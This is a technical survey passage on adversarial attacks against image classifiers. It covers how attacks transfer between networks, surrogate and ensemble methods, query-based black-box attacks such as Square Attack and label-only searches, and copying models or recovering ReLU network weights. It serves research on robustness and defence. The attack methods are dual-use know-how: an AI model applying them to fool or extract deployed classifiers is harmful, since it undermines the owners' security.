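Hwang and colleagues described each architecture by 13 design features and fitted a model to predict the similarity scores from them. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or built from simple fully connected layers) mattered most. The first layer and the size of the input image mattered about as much as the activation function, the type of normalisation and the use of attention. Depthwise convolution, which applies filters with less computation, made little difference.

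However, labels such as "convolutional" can mislead. When the researchers sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity, ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, ended up mostly among transformers. Like many of them, it begins by cutting the image into patches four pixels wide.

The ranking is based on correlations between ready-made networks, which differ in many ways at once. Image size may also matter for reasons that have little to do with what the networks learned. The researchers resized an adversarial example whenever the second network needed a different size, and Su and colleagues had found that resizing alone can greatly reduce transfer.

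One result suggests that the score reflects real differences in what networks learn. Averaging the outputs of two networks reduces errors most when they make different mistakes. Across all 2,346 pairs, averaging tended to help more on unaltered pictures when the two networks were less similar by this score, with a correlation of −0.32 between similarity and improvement.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found a larger role for the training method. On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception v3, all trained on labelled images. They transferred poorly between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture without labels. This may be consistent with Hwang and colleagues' ranking, because Li and colleagues'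 three label-trained networks were all convolutional, while Hwang and colleagues' 69 networks included transformers.

They also tested whether fragile features are useful outside ordinary training. They built images that kept only what a network trained on labels detects, using either an ordinary network, which relies on many fragile features, or a robust one. They then trained new networks on these images by several methods and compared each network's accuracy with that of one trained the same way on natural images. These are the shares of accuracy that remained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

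| Training method | Images from an ordinary network | Images from a robust network |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 65% | 88% |
| Contrastive learning | 7% | 78% |
| Diffusion, which learns to remove noise from images | 14% | 86% |

Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, rather than real features of the images. The distinction makes little difference to transfer, since an attack on a shortcut works on every network that has learned it. In practice, an unusual training method may protect a secret network better than an unusual convolutional design, although an attacker who guessed the method could train a surrogate in the same way.

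Similarity scores could also help owners test how well secrecy protects their models. An owner who tests a ResNet only against attacks made on dissimilar transformers will probably underestimate the risk. A better test would include several surrogates from the ResNet's own group and at least one from each of the others. The owner could also compare the networks' inner representations, which an attacker without the weights cannot do. But *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers still need consistent and fair ways to compare transfer.

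### Features that share directions

A network often has to represent more features than its layers have dimensions. It can do this through superposition, in which features have partly overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, an effect called interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference and transfer when two networks arrange their features in the same way.

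They give an example with three classes and only two dimensions. Each class has one input, which counts as evidence for it, and a direction v in the inner layer. Networks A and B both use v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The third direction is (1, 1)/√2 in A and (1, −1)/√2 in B. To move an image from class 1 to class 2, the best attack changes the input for each class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (v₂ − v₁)

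This gives changes of (−1, 1, 0) for A and (−1, 1, −√2) for B. The attack on B puts half of its squared length into the third input, which has nothing to do with classes 1 and 2. Changing that input helps the attack on B because of interference, but it has no effect on the choice between classes 1 and 2 in A. An attack computed on B is therefore only 71% as effective on A as A's own best attack of the same size. The 71% is also the cosine of the angle between the two attack directions.

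Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence. They varied which inputs tended to be active together, because networks arrange features that are active together in ways that limit interference. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When one pattern linked all the inputs, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. Networks with as many dimensions as classes had no interference, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

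The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. The researchers added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and found that the overlap between class directions predicted which other classes an attack would affect. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Networks with different random starts arranged their classes similarly, but the researchers did not test whether this similarity made attacks transfer.

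Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten also did little to protect these networks. The average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy after attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Interference in the last layer is therefore unlikely to be their main weakness, although features may also interfere in earlier layers.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the broader claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18s, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. They did not test transfer.

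### How features shape the geometry

The feature account mostly explains where the geometry comes from. Suppose that networks A and B each compute a score by adding up features φⱼ(x), with weights aⱼ in one and bⱼ in the other. Their gradients are then Σ aⱼ∇φⱼ and Σ bⱼ∇φⱼ. If the features' own gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the gradient alignment is

cos θ = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

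If two networks each give equal weight to 100 features and share ten of them, the cosine is 0.1, the same as for the two linear classifiers in the earlier example. Alignment can therefore be low because the networks rely on different features.

Experiments that changed the features support the idea that transfer fails because networks learn different features, but only in simple settings. Tramèr and colleagues stopped transfer between a linear and a quadratic model by adding a feature that only the quadratic model could use. Stevinson and colleagues controlled transfer in their small networks by changing the data. Nakkiran used real photographs, but changed the perturbations rather than the networks and tested a single architecture. For a ResNet and a DenseNet trained on the same photographs, the evidence is still mostly correlational.

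Some failures have little to do with differences in learned features. Wu and colleagues found that averaging a surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of an image improves transfer, even though the surrogate's weights and features stay the same. In those cases, the original attack had made poor use of what the two networks already shared.

An attacker whose surrogate lacks the features that the target relies on needs a different surrogate. If the surrogate has those features but the attack exploits the surrogate's quirks instead, a better attack on the same surrogate may be enough.

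## Whether attacks designed to transfer close the gap

PGD and the C&W attack were designed to fool a network whose weights the attacker has, so low transfer rates may be due to the attacks as much as to the networks. Researchers have since published more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer to a second network whose weights are secret. When each pixel can change by up to 16/255, the best of these attacks fool most ordinary networks most of the time, whatever the architecture. They do much worse when the allowed change is small, when the attacker needs a particular wrong label, or when the target has had strong adversarial training.

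### Momentum and random changes to the input

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced MI-FGSM to reduce I-FGSM's overfitting. Its momentum carries the image past small peaks in the loss that other networks may not have. These were the success rates with an Inception v3 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
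|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its transfer rate without reducing its success on the surrogate. The resulting attack won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) changes the picture instead of the update, resizing it at random and padding it with zeros before computing the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the picture, so details that depend on exact pixel positions tend to cancel out, much as they do when an attacker averages gradients over noisy copies.

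The attack transforms the image with probability p at each step, so p = 0 gives plain I-FGSM. At p = 1, the attack tends to transfer much better but is weaker on the surrogate, because the surrogate never processes the original image during the attack. One would expect this trade-off if plain I-FGSM had been overfitting to the surrogate.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that random resizing harms transfer when the surrogate has had adversarial training. A robust network's gradient probably contains less fine detail for the attack to overfit, so resizing may mostly blur the useful part.

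### More weight on skip connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, used the structure of the surrogate itself. Each block of a ResNet combines its skip connection with a few layers, called a residual module:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

The gradient therefore picks up a factor of (1 + rᵢ) at each block, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and rᵢ from the residual module. For three blocks, treating the r's as ordinary numbers, the factors multiply out to

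(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)(1 + r₃) = 1 + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₃ + r₂r₃ + r₁r₂r₃

Each of the eight terms is one route back through the network. The skip gradient method multiplies every r by a constant γ between 0 and 1, so a route through k residual modules has weight γᵏ. At γ = 0.5, the route that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight, and the route through all three modules keeps an eighth of its weight. The method doesn't change the network's outputs and needs no extra computation.

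To test it, the researchers ran PGD with a budget of 16/255 on several surrogates and tried the results on an Inception v3:

| Surrogate | Plain PGD | With the skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23% | 29% |
| ResNet-152 | 27% | 45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 31% | 57% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36% | 65% |

Inception v3 has no skip connections, so the attack was not exploiting a part that both networks share. More likely, the residual modules contribute more of the detail that is specific to one network. Wu and colleagues show that the method works but do not establish why.

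### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also use several surrogates. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that several networks gave to the true label, and looked for a change to the input that lowered the average. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead, which worked better in their tests. A change that fools every surrogate is more likely to depend on something that other networks share.

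The two linear classifiers from the earlier example, whose weights had a cosine similarity of 0.1, show how much this can help.

Now suppose there is a common sign for each input, and that each model's weight has this sign with a probability of 65.8%, independently of the other models. Two models then agree on

0.658² + 0.342² ≈ 55%

of inputs, which gives the same cosine of 0.1. An attacker with nine surrogates can move each input against the sign that most of them have. That majority sign matches the common one on about 84% of inputs and the target's own sign on about 61%, so its cosine with the target is about 0.22. With a budget of 8/255, the target's score falls by 0.68, past its margin of 0.6, so the target makes a mistake.

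| Number of surrogates | Cosine with the target | Fall in the target's score at 8/255 | Fall in the target's score at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Adding surrogates can't make the attack succeed at 4/255, because even an unlimited number would reveal only the common signs, and the target's signs differ from those on about a third of inputs.

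The calculation also depends heavily on the surrogates being independent. Nine identical surrogates would be no better than one, and nine networks of the same family, trained on the same pictures in the same way, probably depart from the common sign in many of the same places.

Tests on real networks are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM with perturbations of up to 16/255 on a ResNet-50 alone, then on a ResNet-50, a VGG-16, a MobileNet-v2 and an Inception v3 together. The success rate against two vision transformers rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. Ghost Networks, an attack that makes extra surrogates by randomly disturbing existing ones, reached only 18.2% on ViT. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of diversity among the surrogates.

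Liu and colleagues found that using several surrogates helped targeted attacks most. Examples made with a single surrogate almost never produced the chosen label on another network, but a large proportion of those made with several did. Their examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-classification service whose weights they did not have.

### Finding a better surrogate

An attacker who can train a network can also make a better surrogate by stopping training early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) reasoned that a partly trained network has learned the general shape of the decision boundary but not the fine detail where an attack gets stuck. They saved a copy of each surrogate after every pass through the training data and attacked the copies.

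Their targets included the DenseNet-121 that Huang and colleagues had released. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, roughly three times what Huang and colleagues had allowed. I-FGSM lowered the DenseNet's accuracy to 21.6% with a fully trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and to 2.1% with a partly trained one. The intermediate-layer attack lowered it to 9.4% with the fully trained surrogate, so switching to the partly trained surrogate helped more than switching to the more elaborate attack.

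Miller and Vosoughi picked the best stopping point after measuring transfer, which a real attacker can't do. But the same point was best for nearly every target and attack, so an attacker could find it by testing on other networks. Miller and Vosoughi conclude that keeping a model's parameters and answers private does not protect it effectively.

The gains varied more on ImageNet. MI-FGSM examples from a partly trained DenseNet-121 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for examples from a fully trained DenseNet-121. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, the figures were 12.6% and 15.1%. With a MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, early stopping hardly helped and sometimes made transfer slightly worse.

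Other methods make many surrogates from one network. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes a network once, then samples variants of it that are all plausible given the training data. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MBA fooled ViT 53.7% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the plain four-network attack.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the type of surrogate. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* attacked Mixer and ResMLP, two networks built from fully connected layers, and found that two transformers were considerably better surrogates than convolutional networks.

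### Surrogates with adversarial training

Awad and colleagues tested whether robust networks make better surrogates. They gave 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and transformers, the same kind of adversarial training and compared them with the ordinary public versions. Testing all pairs would have taken too long, so they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions.

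For each surrogate, they altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures, two from each class, with a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with a gradient averaged over 20 copies of the picture, from nearly black to full brightness. These were the targets' average accuracies, each over 32 pairs:

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
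| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust surrogates were better against both kinds of target, and robust networks were most vulnerable to each other.

The researchers also checked whether this depended on the type of architecture. Accuracy fell to 9.02% between robust convolutional networks and to 11.95% between robust transformers, though the second figure comes from a single pair because the test included only one transformer surrogate and one transformer target. If every pair counts equally, the overall average of 13.16% implies an accuracy of about 22% for the ten robust pairs that crossed from one type to the other. The attack was therefore weaker across types, but it still worked. Robust surrogates also produced stronger attacks than non-robust ones across types, both from convolutional networks to transformers and from transformers to convolutional networks.

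Awad and colleagues think robust networks rely on more meaningful parts of a picture than ordinary ones do. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 responded most to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responded most to feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the bird's visible parts should affect any network that uses those parts to recognise ostriches. This fits the feature account of transfer, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it.

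The models behind the 13.16% figure were adversarially trained with a budget of only 2/255, so the attack was eight times larger than anything they had learned to resist. The training had also lowered their accuracy, and most classified between 57% and 69% of unaltered pictures correctly. If a typical target started at 65%, the attack made about four in five of its correct answers wrong.

Access to the weights still gave an attacker an advantage over the transfer attack. PGD using a robust DenseNet-201's own weights cut the model's accuracy to 9.7% with a perturbation budget of 5/255. An attacker without the weights needed about three times that budget for a similar average effect.

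Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the opposite for ordinary targets, using a budget of 4/255 and a surrogate with much stronger adversarial training. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded more often with ordinary surrogates than with robust ones, by 35 percentage points on average. Robust surrogates did better against robust targets, by about 6 points. Some of the attacks also used queries, but the pattern held for those that didn't. With Ghost Networks, for example, switching from an ordinary to a robust surrogate lowered success on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 49.4% to 18.0% and raised it on a robust Swin from 0.5% to 8.2%.

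The two studies differ in how robust their surrogates were, and Springer and colleagues had already found that a little adversarial training makes a better surrogate than a lot. They also differ in perturbation budget, which seems to matter. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, plain PGD on a robust Swin fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time at 16/255. At 4/255, examples made on the paper's robust ResNet-50 rarely fooled the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't know how the owner trained the target would probably do best to prepare one example on each kind of surrogate.

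### What the newest benchmark found

Wang and colleagues ran most of the published attacks on the same 1,000 pictures with the same budget of 16/255. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 unless an attack needed something else. The table shows some of the success rates. DiffPure is a defence that cleans each picture with an image generator before classifying it.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure |
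|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| MI-FGSM with skip gradient method | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 41.9% | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
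| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

The last three are among the strongest attacks in the benchmark. MEF searches for an adversarial example surrounded by inputs that also have a high loss, so that small differences between networks matter less. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images. OPS extends the idea behind random resizing by averaging gradients over many randomly transformed and slightly perturbed copies of the image.

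The attack success rate on Inception v3 rose from 17.7% to 98.7% with the same surrogate architecture and the same budget. Low transfer between ordinary convolutional networks was therefore mostly due to weak attacks, at least at this budget. The same is largely true of transfer between a convolutional network and a transformer.

The column for the adversarially trained model overstates the attacks' success because it includes pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack. Nearly all the weaker attacks scored between 38% and 42% on this model, which suggests that it would have made most of those errors anyway. OPS scored only about 20 points higher than these attacks, and DRA about 30.

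### Unequal comparisons and visible changes

Researchers do not always test a new attack against the best existing ones. Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method that corrects each gradient using others computed nearby. VMI-FGSM's success rate averaged 52.7% over all the models, compared with 36.3% for the newer AI-FGTM and 39.9% for the newer AdaMSI-FGM. Wang and colleagues also point out that some researchers still test adversarial images without rounding the pixel values. Many recent attacks gain strength by computing far more gradients, and papers should report this extra computation.

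The choice of target models can also make an attack seem to transfer better than it does. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) notes that researchers had tested most such attacks only between convolutional networks, which share some biases. It retested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types. The ranking of the attacks changed, and no single adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

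Papers also differ in how much they let an attack change the input. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy models, collected transfer rates from 12 papers and called the comparison unfair because of this difference.

A budget of 16/255 also changes a picture considerably. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) measured this for a conventional attack from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures:

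| Budget | Success rate | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.79 |
| 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.60 |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that success at 16/255 may therefore come from damage to the picture that would confuse any network, rather than from a weakness the networks share. In its own results at 16/255, however, PGD from a ResNet-50 fooled a ConvNeXt and two transformers only 6.2% of the time on average, while OPS fooled them 71.9% of the time. Both changes were the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference, though OPS may still damage the picture more.

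That 71.9% counts only pictures that every model had classified correctly. On two transformers from the same families as Wang and colleagues' ViT and Swin, OPS scored 65.0% and 67.2%, compared with 90.6% and 96.3% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Errors on unaltered pictures can explain only a little of the difference. The error rate on Wang and colleagues' ViT can't have been much above 7.5%, because I-FGSM's entire success rate on it was no higher than that. The particular versions of the networks probably matter more.

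An attacker cares less about whether a perturbation exploits a shared weakness or simply damages the picture than about whether anyone will notice it. The attacker can freely use a perturbation of 16/255 if only software will examine the file, but may need to stay near 4/255 if the picture also has to pass a careful human check.

### Small budgets

At 4/255, OPS succeeded only 14.3% of the time on the same ConvNeXt and transformers, and PGD succeeded 2.8% of the time. The attacks still worked on the ResNet-50 surrogate, where OPS succeeded 96.4% of the time.

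A small budget hinders transfer much less when the surrogate resembles the target. Djilani and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 using a WideResNet-50, which has a similar design with wider layers. LGV, the attack that continues to train its surrogate, succeeded about 90% of the time. Secret weights therefore protect an ordinary network against faint changes only if attackers lack a similar surrogate, which is unlikely when the network is a fine-tuned version of a popular public model.

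### Chosen labels

Targeted attacks have improved more than early results suggested they would. L2T, which learns at each step which transformations of the picture to use, did best in Wang and colleagues' tests, which ran 300 steps on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. It produced the chosen label 80.5% of the time on VGG-16, 79.4% on Inception v3 and 41.5% on ViT. Their review says that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better, but L2T, which began as an untargeted method, beat all of them in the review's own results. The best transformation attack designed for targeted use reached 64.2%, 44.5% and 23.0% on the same three networks.

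Most of the attacks rarely produced the chosen label on defended models. L2T did so in 0.2% of cases on the adversarially trained model and 2.9% on DiffPure. Only OPS appeared to do well, with 45.2% on the adversarially trained model. That figure may be an error, because OPS reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, and attacks usually succeed more often on undefended models.

Targeted transfer almost disappears at 4/255. The best average success rate in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* was 0.3%, and even at 16/255 it was only 11.7%. Those attacks seem to have run for only ten steps, which is few for a targeted attack, and the tests did not include L2T, so the figures probably understate what a patient attacker could do at 16/255.

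### Robust targets

Defences once looked weak against transferred attacks. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes an attack on four ordinary networks at once. It smooths the gradient to approximate an average over slightly shifted copies of the picture. The resulting examples fooled eight leading defences of the time in 82% of cases on average.

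Stronger adversarial training has made these attacks much less effective. Djilani and colleagues tested nine query-free attacks on a robust ResNet-50 from 2020, using an ordinary surrogate. LGV succeeded about 90% of the time on the undefended version but only 2.9% of the time on the robust one with perturbations limited to 4/255, and none of the other eight did better. Even at 16/255, only attacks that query the target succeeded more than 20% of the time.

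An attacker with the robust ResNet-50's weights could fool it 43.8% of the time at 4/255 using AutoAttack. Hiding the weights therefore lowered the success rate by about 41 percentage points against these transfer attacks. AutoAttack fooled the most robust Swin in the study 26.0% of the time, while the best attack without queries from an ordinary surrogate fooled it about 1% of the time. Robust surrogates narrow the gap, but with Ghost Networks they still fooled the Swin only 8.2% of the time. Secrecy thus adds a good deal of protection to strong adversarial training, as long as the attacker can't query the model.

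Defences that clean the picture first seem to share more weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* computed attacks through one cleaning step and tried them on systems with eight others. The attacks succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time with a perturbation limit of 4/255. But every system, including the surrogate, used the same ResNet-50 after the cleaning step, so the attacker had the classifier's weights and lacked only the details of the cleaning. This is evidence against relying on a secret cleaning step in front of a public classifier, but it doesn't show how well the attacks would work on a classifier with secret weights.

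## What an attacker can learn by querying a secret model

A low transfer rate protects a secret model only if the attacker has no other method of attack. Many models return a prediction for any picture a user submits, and an attacker can use these predictions to search for an adversarial example directly, or to build a copy of the model and attack the copy.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

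If a service returns a probability for every class, the attacker can work out the loss L for any picture they send. To find out how the loss depends on one pixel value, they send the picture x, raise value i by a small amount h, and send it again:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x) ) / h

Here eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. The result is close to the slope that someone with the weights would compute directly. But a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes about 150,000 queries, and an attack with 20 steps takes about three million.

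A rougher estimate is much cheaper. The attacker can change all the values at once in a random direction and measure the slope along it. Suppose they do this for m random directions at right angles to one another, multiply each direction by its slope and add up the results. The cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is typically about

√(m / 150,528)

About 1,500 queries, or 1% of the full number, therefore give a cosine of 0.1. Searching fewer dimensions saves more queries. An attacker who changes blocks of four by four pixels together has only 9,408 numbers to estimate, but loses the finest detail.

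*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes several earlier methods that reduce the number of dimensions similarly. Other methods try only changes of exactly +ε or −ε, because successful perturbations usually change nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed.

Square Attack also uses the largest change allowed, ε, but doesn't estimate a gradient. Its first query adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with one sign per colour channel. If this narrows the true class's lead over the runner-up, the attack keeps the square; otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller during the search. Squares suit convolutional networks because their filters process small square patches, and a square covers more filter positions than any other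 shape of the same area.

The researchers tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and a limit of 10,000 queries. Bandits, in the last column, is an older attack that estimates gradients. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Target | Square Attack failed | Average queries | Median queries | Average queries, Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
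| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 957 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 727 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 394 |

The median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the pictures, before the attacker had learned anything from the model's outputs.

Score-based attacks still need almost as many queries as they did then. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries than Square Attack on the hardest 5% of pictures but more on average. It does better on a vision transformer, where the stripes that Square Attack starts with work poorly. Tariolle and Yger (2026) found in *Opportunistic Target Selection* that some attacks waste queries by drifting between wrong labels, and that settling early on the leading wrong label cut the average number of steps on a ResNet-50 by up to 43%. This made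 no difference to attacks that already compare the true class with the runner-up, as the original Square Attack does.

### When the service returns only a label

Without scores, the attacker can't see whether a small change helped. But they can measure how far they have to go in a direction d before the label changes:

g(d) = the smallest r for which x + r·d gets a wrong label

The attacker uses binary search to find g(d), the distance from the original picture to the model's decision boundary in direction d. They then reverse the signs of some pixels in d and check whether moving the original picture the same distance in the new direction gives a wrong label. If it does, the boundary is closer in that direction, so they keep it. The attack succeeds once g(d) is within the perturbation budget.

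HopSkipJump, the label-only attack that Katzir and Elovici adapted for their transfer tests, instead collects many labels near the boundary to estimate which way it faces. This uses up a small allowance quickly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, compared it with ADBA, a later attack that reverses signs, and with their own method, DPAttack. These are the success rates on an ordinary ResNet-50, again with a budget of 0.05:

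| Query limit | HopSkipJump | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

Much of DPAttack's advantage comes from its starting direction. In a random direction, the ResNet's decision boundary was more than 0.3 away on average, at least six times the budget. DPAttack derives its first direction from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the picture, without querying the model, and the boundary in that direction was 0.078 away on average.

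The same researchers tried four commercial image-labelling services and changed the top label for between 75% and 100% of the pictures, using about 20 queries per picture. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, because a picture may have several acceptable labels. Adversarial training made the attack much harder. DPAttack succeeded against a robust WideResNet on ImageNet only about half the time within 1,000 queries.

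### What a failed transfer is worth

An adversarial example that doesn't transfer can still reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In the earlier case of two linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, an attack on the surrogate with a budget of 8/255 left the target's score at 0.29, still above zero.

The attack moved 4,500 inputs the wrong way for the target. Reversing one of those moves lowers the target's score by another 2 · (8/255) · 0.01, or about 0.00063, so 457 reversals would make the attack succeed. The attacker doesn't know which moves to reverse, but can try them one at a time and keep the reversals that lower the score. About 45% will, so this takes about 1,015 queries. Starting from random signs would take 957 useful reversals and about 1,914 queries, so starting from the failed transfer saves nearly half the queries.

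An attacker can also use a surrogate's gradient to replace part of the estimate. In the 2016 tests on ImageNet networks, the average cosine between the gradients of two ResNets was 0.03 to 0.04. By the square-root formula above, reaching 0.04 takes about 240 random queries, while a public surrogate provides that alignment without any queries to the secret model. Alignment too weak to be useful for a single transfer attempt can therefore be a good first guess for a search.

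A surrogate saves fewer queries the less it resembles the target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that attacks guided by a surrogate become considerably weaker when one network is convolutional and the other is a transformer. *Square Attack* points out that counting only queries ignores the work of training the surrogate, though an attacker who downloads one avoids that work.

*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports some of the lowest query counts, for an attack intended to work across architectures. On ImageNet, it made a DenseNet-169 give the chosen wrong label 93.71% of the time, with an average of 2.12 queries. Two answers contain almost no information about 150,528 pixel values, so nearly everything the attack needed must have come from somewhere other than the target. Against DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, a targeted version succeeded 64% of the time with about 60 queries. A fair comparison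 with Square Attack would require the same limit on how much each attack can change the image.

### Training a copy

An attacker can also use queries to build a better surrogate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which gave them only labels. They sent it a small set of digit images and trained their own network on the labels it returned. They then used their network's gradients to alter the images in the directions that changed its output fastest, had MetaMind label the results, and trained again. After 6,400 queries, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples they computed on their own network.

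Once the attacker has the copy, making each further adversarial example needs no queries. Attacks that rely on queries must start again with every picture, so a copy suits someone who wants to alter thousands of them. Digits are an easy case, however, and copying a large photograph classifier would normally take far more labels.

A copy trained on a secret model's answers imitates those answers without sharing the model's weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals for an attacker: a model that does the same task about as well, one that gives the same output for every input, and the parameters themselves. Agreement on test images shows only that the attacker has reached the first. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) also explains why matching a network's predictions does not identify its parameters.

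Two networks can agree on 98% of a test set and still have quite different boundaries a short distance from each picture, where adversarial examples lie. An attack built on a trained copy of the secret model is therefore still a transfer attack, though the copy is a better surrogate than most. An attacker who recovers the model's exact function can carry out a white-box attack instead.

### Recovering the weights themselves

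Exact recovery of a model's weights exploits the ReLU, the function max(0, z) that many networks apply to each neuron's output. Such a network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its slope changes abruptly wherever a neuron switches on or off. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) describes how an attacker finds these changes in slope and uses them to work out the weights.

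Take a network with one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 6 and −2 on one side of the kink and both 0 on the other. The difference is (6, −2), so the second weight must be −1/3 of the first. The attacker can't tell that the factors were 2 and 3, but doesn't need to, since 6 · max(0, x₁ − x₂/3) is the same function. In a larger network, the other neurons add the same slopes on both sides of the kink, so they cancel out in the difference. The attacker must still determine which side of its kink each neuron is active on, and then repeat the procedure for the next layer.

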